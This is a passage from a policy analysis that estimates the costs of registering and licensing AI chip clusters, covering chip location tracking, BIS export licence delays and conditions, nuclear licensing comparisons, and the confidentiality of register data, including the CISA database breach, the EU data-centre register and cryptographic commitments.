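CBO also concluded that the bill's private-sector mandates, the duties it would impose on companies, would cost less than $214 million a year. That is the 2026 threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which requires CBO to look for such costs. The conclusion covers only one duty, not the bill's whole cost to industry. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing a licence would have to give BIS information when it asked, and CBO expected them to have that information ready.

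That figure excludes almost all of the cost of the checks themselves. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and BIS does not have to presume that it will approve one. CBO therefore treats a new condition on the licence as one of the terms of a permission that the exporter was never entitled to, and does not count it as a mandate under the 1995 law. That conclusion would be the same however much exporters spent on software, servers and auditors.

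Installation alone could cost more than BIS's new staff. If 1,000 foreign data centres each spent 80 hours installing and testing the software, at $200 an hour, the total would be $16 million, mostly in the first year. CBO also expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill. It included the resulting fines for violations, which it thought would be tiny, but a budget estimate does not include exporters' lost sales.

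A domestic register would probably look more expensive in a CBO estimate, even with the same technology and number of chips. An American company needs no licence to run chips at home, so requiring it to install location software would presumably count as a mandate, and CBO would have to estimate its cost.

### Objections to tracking the chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. SIA president John Neuffer objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could damage foreign trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

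It was fair to call the technology "untested" if that meant untested at scale. Researchers had made timed signals work on H100s, but that doesn't show how often the method would fail across thousands of data centres with different networks. CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry cannot oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. A trial on a few thousand chips would settle much of this argument and, by IAPS's lower estimate, would cost little.

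The claim that tracking might be unworkable has held up less well. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling tracking software "technically feasible to develop". Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. As a sponsor, he also has an interest in the answer, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

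Air-gapped data centres are harder to check because they cannot use timed signals. Supporters reply that the bill allows inspections and declarations instead, and CBO also mentions both in its description of the House committee's version. But each alternative is either more expensive than timed signals or easier to cheat, and secretive owners may be more likely to keep their sites offline.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that tracking would make chips less secure. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn the location of chips in military or government systems, or disable them, and old chips could keep the flaw for years. The Center compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw the next year,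 and the device was never widely adopted.

The comparison fits timed signals poorly, since a chip can sign a reply without giving anyone access to its computations. The risk that attackers could disable chips comes mostly from kill switches, which turn chips off remotely. Nvidia criticized kill switches and secret backdoors in August 2025, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the bill would not require a kill switch. The Center's worry about later laws is more reasonable, because the Senate bill also called for a study of ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. Some proposals would go further by having chips check their own licences.

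Exposed information is a more immediate risk. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs through monitoring software that nearly 300 organisations had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Anyone could read the chips' models and, on some systems, their unique identifiers. Lava had also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the software, and Nvidia then fixed it. The software was an ordinary maintenance tool that owners had set up carelessly, and nobody took control of a chip through it. Location software could leak information in the same way, so owners would have to keep it patched for as long as they kept the chips.

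The Center also expects the mechanisms to slow the chips down. If a cluster of 50,000 H100s lost 0.1 percent of its capacity, its owner would lose the work of 50 chips, worth $1.5 million at $30,000 each, which is more than IAPS's lower estimate for the entire system. But a timed check should use far less capacity. If each chip stopped for a full second every day to respond, the cluster would lose the work of about half a chip. Slowdown is therefore a much stronger objection to new security hardware that runs continuously than to timed signals.

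### Nvidia's requirement and the bill's progress

Nvidia has since begun to require tracking for some of its customers. In early November 2026 it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. It will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

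Customers install the Fleet Intelligence software on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia told reporters in December 2025 that it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not said when the new requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations for government audits. The article also reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not of the older generation that includes the H100. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

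The decision suggests that tracking can work, at least for connected data centres with a reason to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Nvidia has not published what it spends on the software or the visits. A government could rely on Nvidia's checks almost for free, but it would be trusting a seller to report on its own customers. Before the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected smuggling, by saying that Nvidia had counted all its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's counts may be accurate, but if investigators find otherwise, a register that depended on them would have been wrong about a customer that C4ADS links to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases.

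The Chip Security Act would replace this voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, as Eastland reported the next day. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

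The original bill allowed 180 days to put location checks in place. According to Transformer, major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, while IAPS thought a software system could be ready in as little as six months. If the final law keeps the original deadline, companies will have to start with software, inspections and declarations, whatever hardware BIS might prefer later.

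## What does a licence cost on top of registration?

Under a register, a company can install its chips and report them a few days later, so the chips keep running even if officials are slow to process the entry. Under a licence, the company must ask first, and its chips stay off while officials decide whether to refuse, approve or approve with conditions.

A licensed owner still bears nearly all the costs of registration, because officials need the same facts about chips, location and ownership to judge an application. The owner must also prepare the application, pay any fee, wait for a decision without knowing what it will be, and comply with the licence's conditions. For a large cluster, the delay can cost far more than the paperwork, but it is also the cost a government can most easily avoid.

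### The application and the fee

The application form itself costs little to complete. In 2025 BIS ended a standing permission that had let American suppliers ship to three chip plants in China without individual licences. BIS expected this to add about 1,000 applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). That is about half an hour per application, or $100 at $200 an hour.

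Exporters use the same "Multipurpose Application Form" for all kinds of goods (Federal Register, 2025). Half an hour may be enough to copy in facts that the applicant already has, but it can't be enough to trace who owns each customer of a data centre, or for a lawyer to decide whether the shipment needs a licence. An application to run a large cluster would probably take closer to the 333 hours that BIS expected its 2024 questionnaire to take.

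BIS charges exporters nothing to apply. A fee for a cluster licence would mostly be a transfer from applicants to taxpayers.

### A month of waiting

Suppose a company has spent $4 billion to install 100,000 chips, or $40,000 per chip including servers and networking. It writes the chips off over five years and could have earned 10 percent a year on the money elsewhere.

The chips then lose $800 million of their value each year, or about $67 million a month. The capital tied up in them costs another $400 million a year, or about $33 million a month. If the cluster stands idle for a month while officials consider the application, the company loses about $100 million, or $1,000 per chip. That is about 1,500 times the $67,000 that a year's filing would cost.

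An estimate based on rental income is similar. A chip that customers rented 70 percent of the time at $2 an hour would bring in about $1,020 a month before electricity costs.

The least certain assumption is how the chips lose value. They do so mainly because faster ones come out, so they lose value even when idle. If they mostly wore out through use instead, an idle month would save some of their working life and the loss would be closer to $33 million. But the value could also fall unevenly. If the chips lost 30 percent of their price in the first year, a month's wait at the start would cost $133 million.

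Most of this loss is a loss to society as well as to the company. A developer who planned to use the cluster may be able to rent another one, but the chips still age while they sit idle.

### Reviewing the application while the site is built

The company loses that money only if the decision comes after the site is ready. Large data centres take many months to build, and officials can review the application during that time. The table shows the loss for the same 100,000 chips if construction takes 12 months.

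| When the company applies | Review takes 3 months | Review takes 6 months | Review takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When construction starts | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two months before the site is ready | $100 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| When the site is ready | $300 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

A cautious company would wait for an answer on its licence application before having the chips delivered. It would still pay for an empty building while it waited, but that would cost less than idle chips.

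If a government bans construction before it approves the licence, the whole review time is added to the project's schedule, however early the company applies. To avoid delays, the government also has to accept an application based on plans. A company settles the address, operator and power supply early, but it may not choose its chips until a few months before they arrive, since a newer model may come out. If the licence set a maximum total capacity instead of listing chip models, the company could change its order without a second review.

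Even with early review, a company that builds while it waits may be refused a licence and end up with a cluster it can't switch on. Suppose 2 percent of applicants were refused and each had to resell its chips at a 20 percent loss. The loss on this cluster would be $800 million, so the expected cost for each applicant would be $16 million, over 200 times the cost of a year's filing. Lenders would notice the risk too, and if they charged an extra quarter of a percentage point on $4 billion, the company would pay $10 million more a year.

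Clear criteria would reduce both sums. If a government only wants to know where a cluster is and to be able to reach somebody who can shut it down, it could promise a licence to any applicant who meets those two requirements. It can't promise much if it judges each case on broad grounds of national security, and investors would have to guess whether a licence would be granted.

### How quickly BIS decides

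BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in the 2023 fiscal year. It received about 38,000 applications and denied about 2 percent of them. American rules give BIS and the other reviewing agencies 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, although the count can be paused while an applicant answers questions.

For the cluster in the example, 38 idle days would cost about $125 million and 90 days about $300 million. Either period would fit easily within a year of construction. But the average covers every kind of controlled product, and a request to send thousands of AI chips abroad is much harder to judge than most. The worst cases also matter more to a builder than the average, because a review that usually takes 38 days but sometimes takes a year is harder to plan around than one that always takes 90.

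In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The agency was making decisions more slowly than normal, but the form was no longer than before, so an estimate of paperwork hours would not have included the delay.

Hiring more staff would cost much less than the delay. A BIS employee costs about $240,000 a year on the Congressional Budget Office's figures. The idle cluster, at $100 million a month, loses that much in less than two hours. If a domestic licence brought in 100 applications a year and each took officials 200 hours, about 11 full-time reviewers could handle them for $2.7 million a year. Hiring twice as many to prevent a queue would add another $2.7 million a year, which is less than the cost of delaying one cluster of this size by a day. It would be harder to find people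 who can do the work and to keep them when AI companies pay more.

### The November 2026 rule

The existing rule closest to cluster licensing is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. It governs exports and foreign data centres. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, so the rule does not apply to them even when a Chinese company rents them. The rule can therefore show how a licence for computing capacity works, but not what a licence for domestic clusters would cost.

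A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips in each, exceed that threshold. It takes roughly 750 H100s to reach it, which would cost about $30 million at $40,000 each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low".

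BIS also treats a later change of use as a new transfer, so a data centre's operator may need a licence even if someone else imported the chips.

#### Sellers and data centres with no restricted customers

Much of the cost will fall on businesses that never need a licence, because they still have to show that they don't need one. A seller must collect the data centre's checks on its customers and be ready to give them to BIS. The checks must show whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

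Sometimes a data centre would need more than a list of its customers. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The data centre would have to ask its customers what they do for their own clients, and many will have promised to keep that work confidential.

If a data centre had 200 business customers and spent two hours a year checking each one, it would spend 400 hours, or $80,000. That is more than BIS expected the owner of a giant cluster to spend on quarterly reports, and the data centre might have only a thousand chips. A site with three large tenants would need fewer hours. A cloud company with thousands of small customers would need software to do most of the checking.

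The first law firms to write about the rule agree that the burden is heavy, but they don't estimate its cost. Holland & Knight describes it as significant for chip designers, factories, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have little reason to call a rule easy. Their descriptions of what companies have to do are still useful, because anybody can check them against the rule.

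Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies a cost beyond the hours counted. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network, so the firm advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator that did so would be less able to move work to sites with spare chips. If that left 1 percent more of a 100,000-chip cluster idle, it would cost about $12 million a year.

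#### Ninety days for existing operators

Operators of data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence. Applying by then is not enough, and operators without a licence "face future export restrictions". If an operator takes 30 days to gather its customer records, BIS has 60 days left to decide before the deadline. If BIS then takes the full 90 days it is allowed, the operator misses the deadline through no fault of its own.

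The comment period runs until 19 January, so operators also have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS hasn't said which prohibition such a licence would lift or defined "significant" computing power, although the agency seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. The firm also doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of the rule. BIS had earlier told companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to change that, which has not become law.

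BIS now also argues that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims about past conduct contestable. An operator that followed the earlier advice must decide whether to report conduct that may have been lawful, and legal advice on that question could easily cost more than the application.

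A refusal under this rule would cost less than a refusal to let a cluster run at all, because the data centre could keep its chips and rent them to other customers. If it took two months to find new customers for 750 H100s, it would lose about $1.5 million at $1,000 per chip per month. It would lose more if Chinese companies had been paying more than other customers would.

#### One delivery reported, another licensed

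The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Holland & Knight adds that a licence is also required for the United Arab Emirates, unless every party to the deal is on an approved list. In the five countries, BIS exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, as long as the seller files a monthly report.

To compare reporting with licensing, suppose two data centres in Malaysia each order 10,000 of the same chips, one owned by an American company and the other by a Malaysian one. The American company's supplier can ship at once. By the first business day of the next month, the supplier has to report the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). If each report took four hours,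 a year of reports would cost about $9,600.

The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case. It considers how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators, which the buyer can do little about. If the building is finished and the decision takes 38 days, the buyer loses 38 days' use of 10,000 chips. At $1,000 per chip per month, that would be about $12.5 million, but the figure is probably too high because the buyer may not have paid for the chips yet, and the seller could send them to another customer while demand is strong. The buyer would still have an empty building, staff to pay and perhaps customers who won't wait.

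Either procedure gives BIS nearly the same facts about where the chips went. A licence also gives it the power to refuse an application. That power matters for keeping chips away from China, but officials preparing for a halt would mostly need to know where the chips went.

### Conditions that last as long as the chips

Approval can also be expensive. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer has to screen its remote users, and a third party has to test the chips before they leave the United States.

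The testing adds a small cost to each shipment. The limit on sales costs the seller nothing unless Chinese buyers want more than the permitted amount, in which case the seller loses the profit on every chip it can't ship. Counting applications would not measure this loss, because the seller would file the same form either way.

Conditions on a domestic cluster might cover security, location checks or the choice of customers. A condition that reduced the useful output of 100,000 chips by 1 percent would cost $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years. The five-year cost is more than half that of a month's delay, and applicants couldn't avoid it by applying early. A government that wants a licence only for readiness would save applicants a lot of money by leaving out conditions that serve other purposes.

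### Tiers in the March 2026 draft

A draft American export rule of March 2026 divided chip purchases into three tiers. The lowest covered up to 1,000 chips and the highest covered 200,000 or more. The government withdrew the draft, so its design can be studied, but there is no record of what companies or officials spent.

At the prices used above, a month's delay would cost 2.5 percent of the purchase price in every tier, or $1 million on 1,000 chips and $200 million on 200,000. The case for treating small purchases more lightly therefore rests on reviewers' time rather than on the cost of delay. Officials may need nearly as many hours to check a small buyer as a large one, even though the small buyer has far fewer chips. If they can clear small purchases with a short form, they have more time for the few that could support a leading training run.

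Tiers also give buyers a reason to split their orders. A company wanting 1,500 chips could place two orders of 750 through different subsidiaries and stay in the lowest tier each time. To prevent this, officials would have to add up purchases by owner, which again requires checking who controls each company. The November rule prevents a similar trick by counting linked data centres together. But it has only one threshold, so a supplier just over it faces the same licence requirement as one a hundred times larger.

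### Proposals for permission at home

Three proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law, would require the domestic industry to get some form of permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill from September 2026. Representative Pramila Jayapal has a framework based on charters. Representative Bill Foster, the co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a licence that each chip would have to check.

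The cost of any such scheme would depend on whether the permission applied to a company, a site or a chip. A charter usually applies to a company. An American national bank, for example, needs one before it opens, and then operates under continuing supervision. If AI charters worked the same way, a developer would wait once and could then add clusters without asking again. If each cluster needed its own licence, a developer that opened four clusters of 100,000 chips in a year would lose $400 million if licensing delayed each by a month. With a charter already in place, it would avoid that loss.

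A charter would concentrate the risk more, however, because a company that lost its charter might have to stop everything, while one that lost a site licence could carry on elsewhere. Lenders would care about that difference. The government would also have to supervise chartered companies between applications, so it would need permanent staff even in years when nobody applied. Officials preparing for a halt would still need a register, because a charter identifies the company but doesn't show where its chips are.

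### What nuclear fees can and cannot show

A licence for each site would resemble the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licences for power reactors. In 2025 the Commission charged a little over $300 per staff hour for most reviews, plus an annual fee of a little over $5 million for each operating power reactor.

Fees of that size would hardly affect the owner of a large cluster. If officials spent 10,000 hours on an application, about a year's work for five people, the bill would be a little over $3 million. The annual fee would be about 0.13 percent of what the 100,000 chips cost. Together, the bill and the annual fee would equal the loss from leaving the cluster idle for two and a half days.

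A long wait for a licence would also be expensive. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. Four years is a tenth of a reactor's initial 40-year licence, but four-fifths of the working life of a chip written off over five years. Leaving a cluster idle for that long would cost its owner more than the chips did.

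A cluster review shouldn't take so long if its purpose is readiness. Nuclear regulators have to judge whether a complicated machine could release radiation in an earthquake, a flood or a loss of cooling, and they can't easily correct a mistake once the plant is built. Officials preparing for a halt need to confirm who runs a cluster, where it is and how to shut it down. If they also had to decide whether the models trained on it would be safe, the review would be more like a nuclear one, and probably harder, because there are no agreed tests for that.

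The Commission's licences for companies and hospitals that use small radioactive sources are a better guide to the paperwork. Many of these licensees pay thousands of dollars in fees, not millions. Inspectors need to know who holds each source and whether that person can keep it safe, which is roughly what a government would want to know about chips. The comparison is imperfect because a radioactive source is dangerous whoever owns it, while a few hundred chips matter for a halt only if somebody can combine them with many more.

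### A licence that the chip checks

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted chips not to start up unless they were licensed under export controls. The government could use the same mechanism to enforce a domestic licence.

Extra hardware would probably be a small part of the cost. Even if the small security blocks that Ansari describes raised the price of a $30,000 chip by 1 percent, the owner of 100,000 chips would pay an extra $30 million once, about as much as it would lose if the chips sat idle for nine days. Design and testing would add to the cost, and a chipmaker would spread that expense over all its customers.

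Mistakes could cost more than the circuits. If a paper licence expires because of a clerical error, the owner can keep the cluster running while a lawyer phones the agency, but if the licence is in the chip, the cluster stops. A one-day shutdown would cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $3.3 million, and a fault in the renewal service could stop many owners' clusters on the same day. Even if only one chip in 1,000 were wrongly disabled at any given time, the same owner would lose the use of 100 chips, or $1.2 million a year.

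Longer permissions would protect owners from most of these failures. If each permission lasted 30 days and the chip renewed it every week, the renewal service could be down for about three weeks before any chip stopped. But a government that ordered a halt and stopped issuing renewals would have to wait up to 30 days for the last permissions to expire. With one-day permissions, the chips would stop within a day of the order, but a one-day failure of the renewal service would also stop them.

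## What business secrets would a register hold, and how safe would they be?

A government that registers or licenses clusters will have a file on each one, and parts of that file would be worth money to somebody else. In its 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. BIS gave no dollar estimate of the harm from a leak. That harm would depend on which facts the file held and how many of them outsiders could already find.

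### What each part of an entry gives away

If a company registered a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the entry would give the owner, the site, the number and type of chips, the network, any planned expansion and the tenants.

Companies often build large sites through subsidiaries and joint ventures, so the real owner may not be obvious. A rival that learned the owner's name could see who was paying for whose capacity. With the same information, an investor might discover commitments that were hard to find in the company's accounts, and a foreign intelligence service would know whose staff to recruit or hack.

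The address would help a rival estimate the company's electricity costs and poach its technicians. A hostile state could use it to look for the cables and substations that keep the site running.

A rival could use the number and type of chips to work out how quickly the company could train its next model. For instance, a run of 10^26 operations would take this cluster about a month. An investor could estimate that renting out the cluster would bring in about $100 million a month.

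The network field would show whether the chips could train one large model together or only do many small jobs. A detailed wiring plan would be worth more to a rival, because making many chips work together efficiently is hard. An intruder could look up known flaws in the network equipment.

Expansion plans are probably the most valuable field while they are current. If a supplier knew that the company needed 50,000 more chips by spring, it could hold out for a higher price. A 1 percent increase on chips priced at $40,000 each would add $20 million, about 300 times the estimated cost of a year's filing. A trader who knew the plans could also buy the supplier's shares before the order became public. Most of this value disappears once the chips arrive.

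The tenants' names are a cloud company's customer list, and with that list a competitor could offer each of them a lower price. The tenants have secrets too, since how much capacity they rent is a clue to what they plan to train or how many users they serve. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which building ran a particular developer's models, or the army's.

Outsiders can already learn a lot about a data centre's location and power. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and substations, permits often list floor area and backup generators, and companies announce their biggest sites to impress investors. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, December 2026) estimates energy use, water use and emissions for thousands of European data-centre projects.

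But a site's power capacity is a poor guide to how many chips it holds, or which kind. If each H100 needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 140-megawatt site could hold 100,000 of them. The same site might also be half empty, or full of newer chips that do several times as much work per watt. And nobody could detect a thousand chips in a shared building from above.

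| Field | What outsiders can often find already | What officials would need for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A subsidiary's name on a permit | The company that controls the chips |
| Site | The address, if the site is large | The address |
| Chips | A rough range, based on power supply | A count by type |
| Network | Very little | Whether fast links connect the chips |
| Planned expansion | Announced projects and visible construction | Expected delivery dates, at most |
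| Tenants | Announced deals | Any tenant that controls its own chips, and someone who can shut down the site |

A government preparing for a halt would therefore need the sites' addresses, but not wiring plans or most tenants' names. An enemy that obtained the register could use it to choose targets for air strikes or sabotage, ranking the sites by capacity to work out how few it needed to hit. It could probably find the largest sites without the register, but the register would show which buildings were full and where the less conspicuous ones were.

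### What American law protects

Information can get out of a register if the government publishes it, another agency uses it, an employee leaks it or an intruder steals it. American law protects more against publication than against the other three.

BIS planned to treat companies' answers as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars the government from disclosing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anybody request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers at least information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Chip counts and tenant lists would probably qualify,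 but the address of a site the company had already announced would not.

Both protections have gaps. Section 705 lets the president decide when to make an exception, so a later president may take a different view of information a company has already filed. It would also protect only what BIS collected under the Defense Production Act, so a register created by a new law would need its own confidentiality clause. The information act's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold records from Congress.

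Neither law clearly stops other parts of the government from using the information. BIS surveys industry at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, according to the notice. BIS wanted the AI answers partly to decide which models were secure enough to use in defence products, so a company might have been describing its weaknesses to a future customer. Antitrust and export-control investigators could also use ownership and tenant records. The public might benefit from those investigations, but a company that feared them would want to disclose as little as possible. Congress could reduce that fear by requiring a court order for any use other than preparing for or enforcing a halt.

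Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. That would deter most of them, though someone who knew about a $2 billion chip order in advance could make a lot of money from it. The simplest precaution is to let very few people see the register. One covering 50 companies would need only about four officials, and the system could record every entry they opened.

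No confidentiality law stops a thief, and BIS planned to receive its quarterly notices by email.

### The break-in at the chemical-facility database

An intruder has broken into a system that held a US government register of dangerous sites. From 2007 to 2023, facilities holding more than set amounts of certain chemicals had to report them so that officials could check how well the facilities were protected against terrorists. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, kept the filings in a database called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

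The intrusion lasted from 23 to 26 January 2024, according to a letter that CISA (2024) sent to the companies. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands on someone else's machine, on an Ivanti remote-access device. The intruder used the shell several times over two days before CISA noticed and took the system offline. Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data or moved beyond the device. CISA had encrypted the data, and the intruder could not reach the keys.

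Nobody has shown that the intruder stole any secrets, but CISA could not rule it out. The files at risk included the quantities of chemicals at each facility and how they were stored, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. Facilities that CISA considered high-risk had also described their alarms, barriers and cybersecurity, and the locations of their security features. BIS's planned questions about physical security and cybersecurity would have created a similar record for AI developers.

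The suspected exposure also cost money. CISA had to notify companies, hold webinars, set up a call centre and offer 18 months of identity protection to people whose details the facilities had submitted for terrorism checks. It had never collected those people's addresses, so it asked the facilities to contact them without compensation. Its letter to the companies was dated 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion. That was the first official disclosure, although officials had acknowledged the breach to the press since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024). A chip owner's expansion plan could lose most of its value in that time.

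CISA's system also still held filings from as far back as 2007, six months after Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. A chip register could limit the damage from a theft by deleting tenant lists and expansion plans as soon as they are out of date, while keeping the sales history that officials need to trace chips.

If a company had a 1 in 50 chance each year of a leak that cost it $20 million, its expected loss would be $400,000 a year, six times the cost of filing. Both the probability and the $20 million are guesses, but they show why a company might object to a register even if the forms were short.

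### What the EU keeps secret about data centres

The European Union has a working register of data centres, though it was created to save energy. Since September 2024, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) has required annual reports from operators whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough power for at most about 700 H100s, so the rule can cover data centres with far fewer chips than a leading developer uses.

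The operator reports the centre's name, owner, municipality, floor area, energy and water use, storage capacity and data traffic. It doesn't have to report how many AI chips it has, but a rival could still learn a lot from the other figures. For example, if a centre's 100 megawatts of computing equipment used 613 gigawatt-hours in a year, it ran at about 70 percent of full power on average, which suggests how much spare capacity the operator had. Operators also report how much backup they have for power and cooling, which could help a saboteur.

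Some of these facts belong to tenants, who install their own servers in a building that another company runs. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade group, worried about the confidentiality of data that tenants would have to share with the building's operator. The regulation lets operators collect the figures through an anonymous internal system. In a chip register, tenants could file directly with the government, although more companies would then have to file.

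The Commission can see every report, and each country can see those from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The database gives an average for a type or size of data centre only if at least three centres fall into that group. But the regulation sets no such minimum for national totals, so in a country with only two reporting centres, each operator could subtract its own electricity use from the total to find the other's.

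The regulation treats everything else about an individual centre as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, traced that clause to nearly identical suggestions from Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE. An EU official replied that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them.

Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause may violate the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes how reporters requested the figures in all 27 member states. Lighthouse Reports has also complained to the committee that oversees the treaty (*Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026). A chip register that left out energy and water use would give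 such campaigners less to ask for.

Secrecy has not persuaded most operators to file. Schmidt and Joyner found that only 36 percent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data reliable. According to their sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each centre's figures. The Commission may be right, and even fewer operators might have filed without the confidentiality clause. But a government that relied on a register this incomplete to order a halt would miss nearly two-thirds of the eligible sites.

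The Commission has since decided to publish some of the information. Under a rule it announced in September 2026, each reporting centre would get a public label by 15 August 2027, with grades for energy and water efficiency. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). A draft by the European Commission (2026) would also put the centre's name, operator and location on the label. Total electricity use would stay confidential, and centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt from reporting, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). Chip owners could reasonably conclude that information they give a register in confidence may later be published.

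### Registering a cluster without revealing everything

A government cannot lose information that it never held in readable form. With a cryptographic commitment, a company can fix its entry now and reveal it later:

1. The company writes its entry in a standard format and adds a long random number.
2. Its software runs both through a hash function, which turns them into a short code. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the entry.
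3. The government stores the code and the date.
4. When officials need the entry, the company gives them the original text and the random number. They run the same function and check that the codes match. If the company had changed a single digit, they would not.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a thief who knew the rest of an entry could try every chip count up to a million in seconds.

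The company can also make a separate code for each server, combine the codes in pairs, and repeat until only one is left. It could then prove that one server's record was part of the original entry for a 6,250-server cluster by showing only that record and 13 other codes. An inspector checking 60 servers could see their 60 records and nothing about the rest.

Hash functions are mature and widely used. Setting up the system would cost a company $8,000 if it took 40 hours at $200 an hour. But a company could commit to a false entry, and one that meant to defy a halt could refuse to reveal its entry. The government would therefore need the address, the chip count and a contact in readable form. Commitments are better suited to expansion plans, because a company could reveal last year's plan after the chips had arrived, and officials could then check whether it had told the truth.

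A third party could hold the full entry, so that a company couldn't block access by refusing to cooperate. The company would encrypt the entry and split the key into five parts, any three of which could open it. A court, an auditor and BIS might each hold one part, with two other bodies holding the rest. A thief would have to steal at least three parts to read the entry. It might also be harder to order a custodian outside the government to delete its records than it was with FinCEN.

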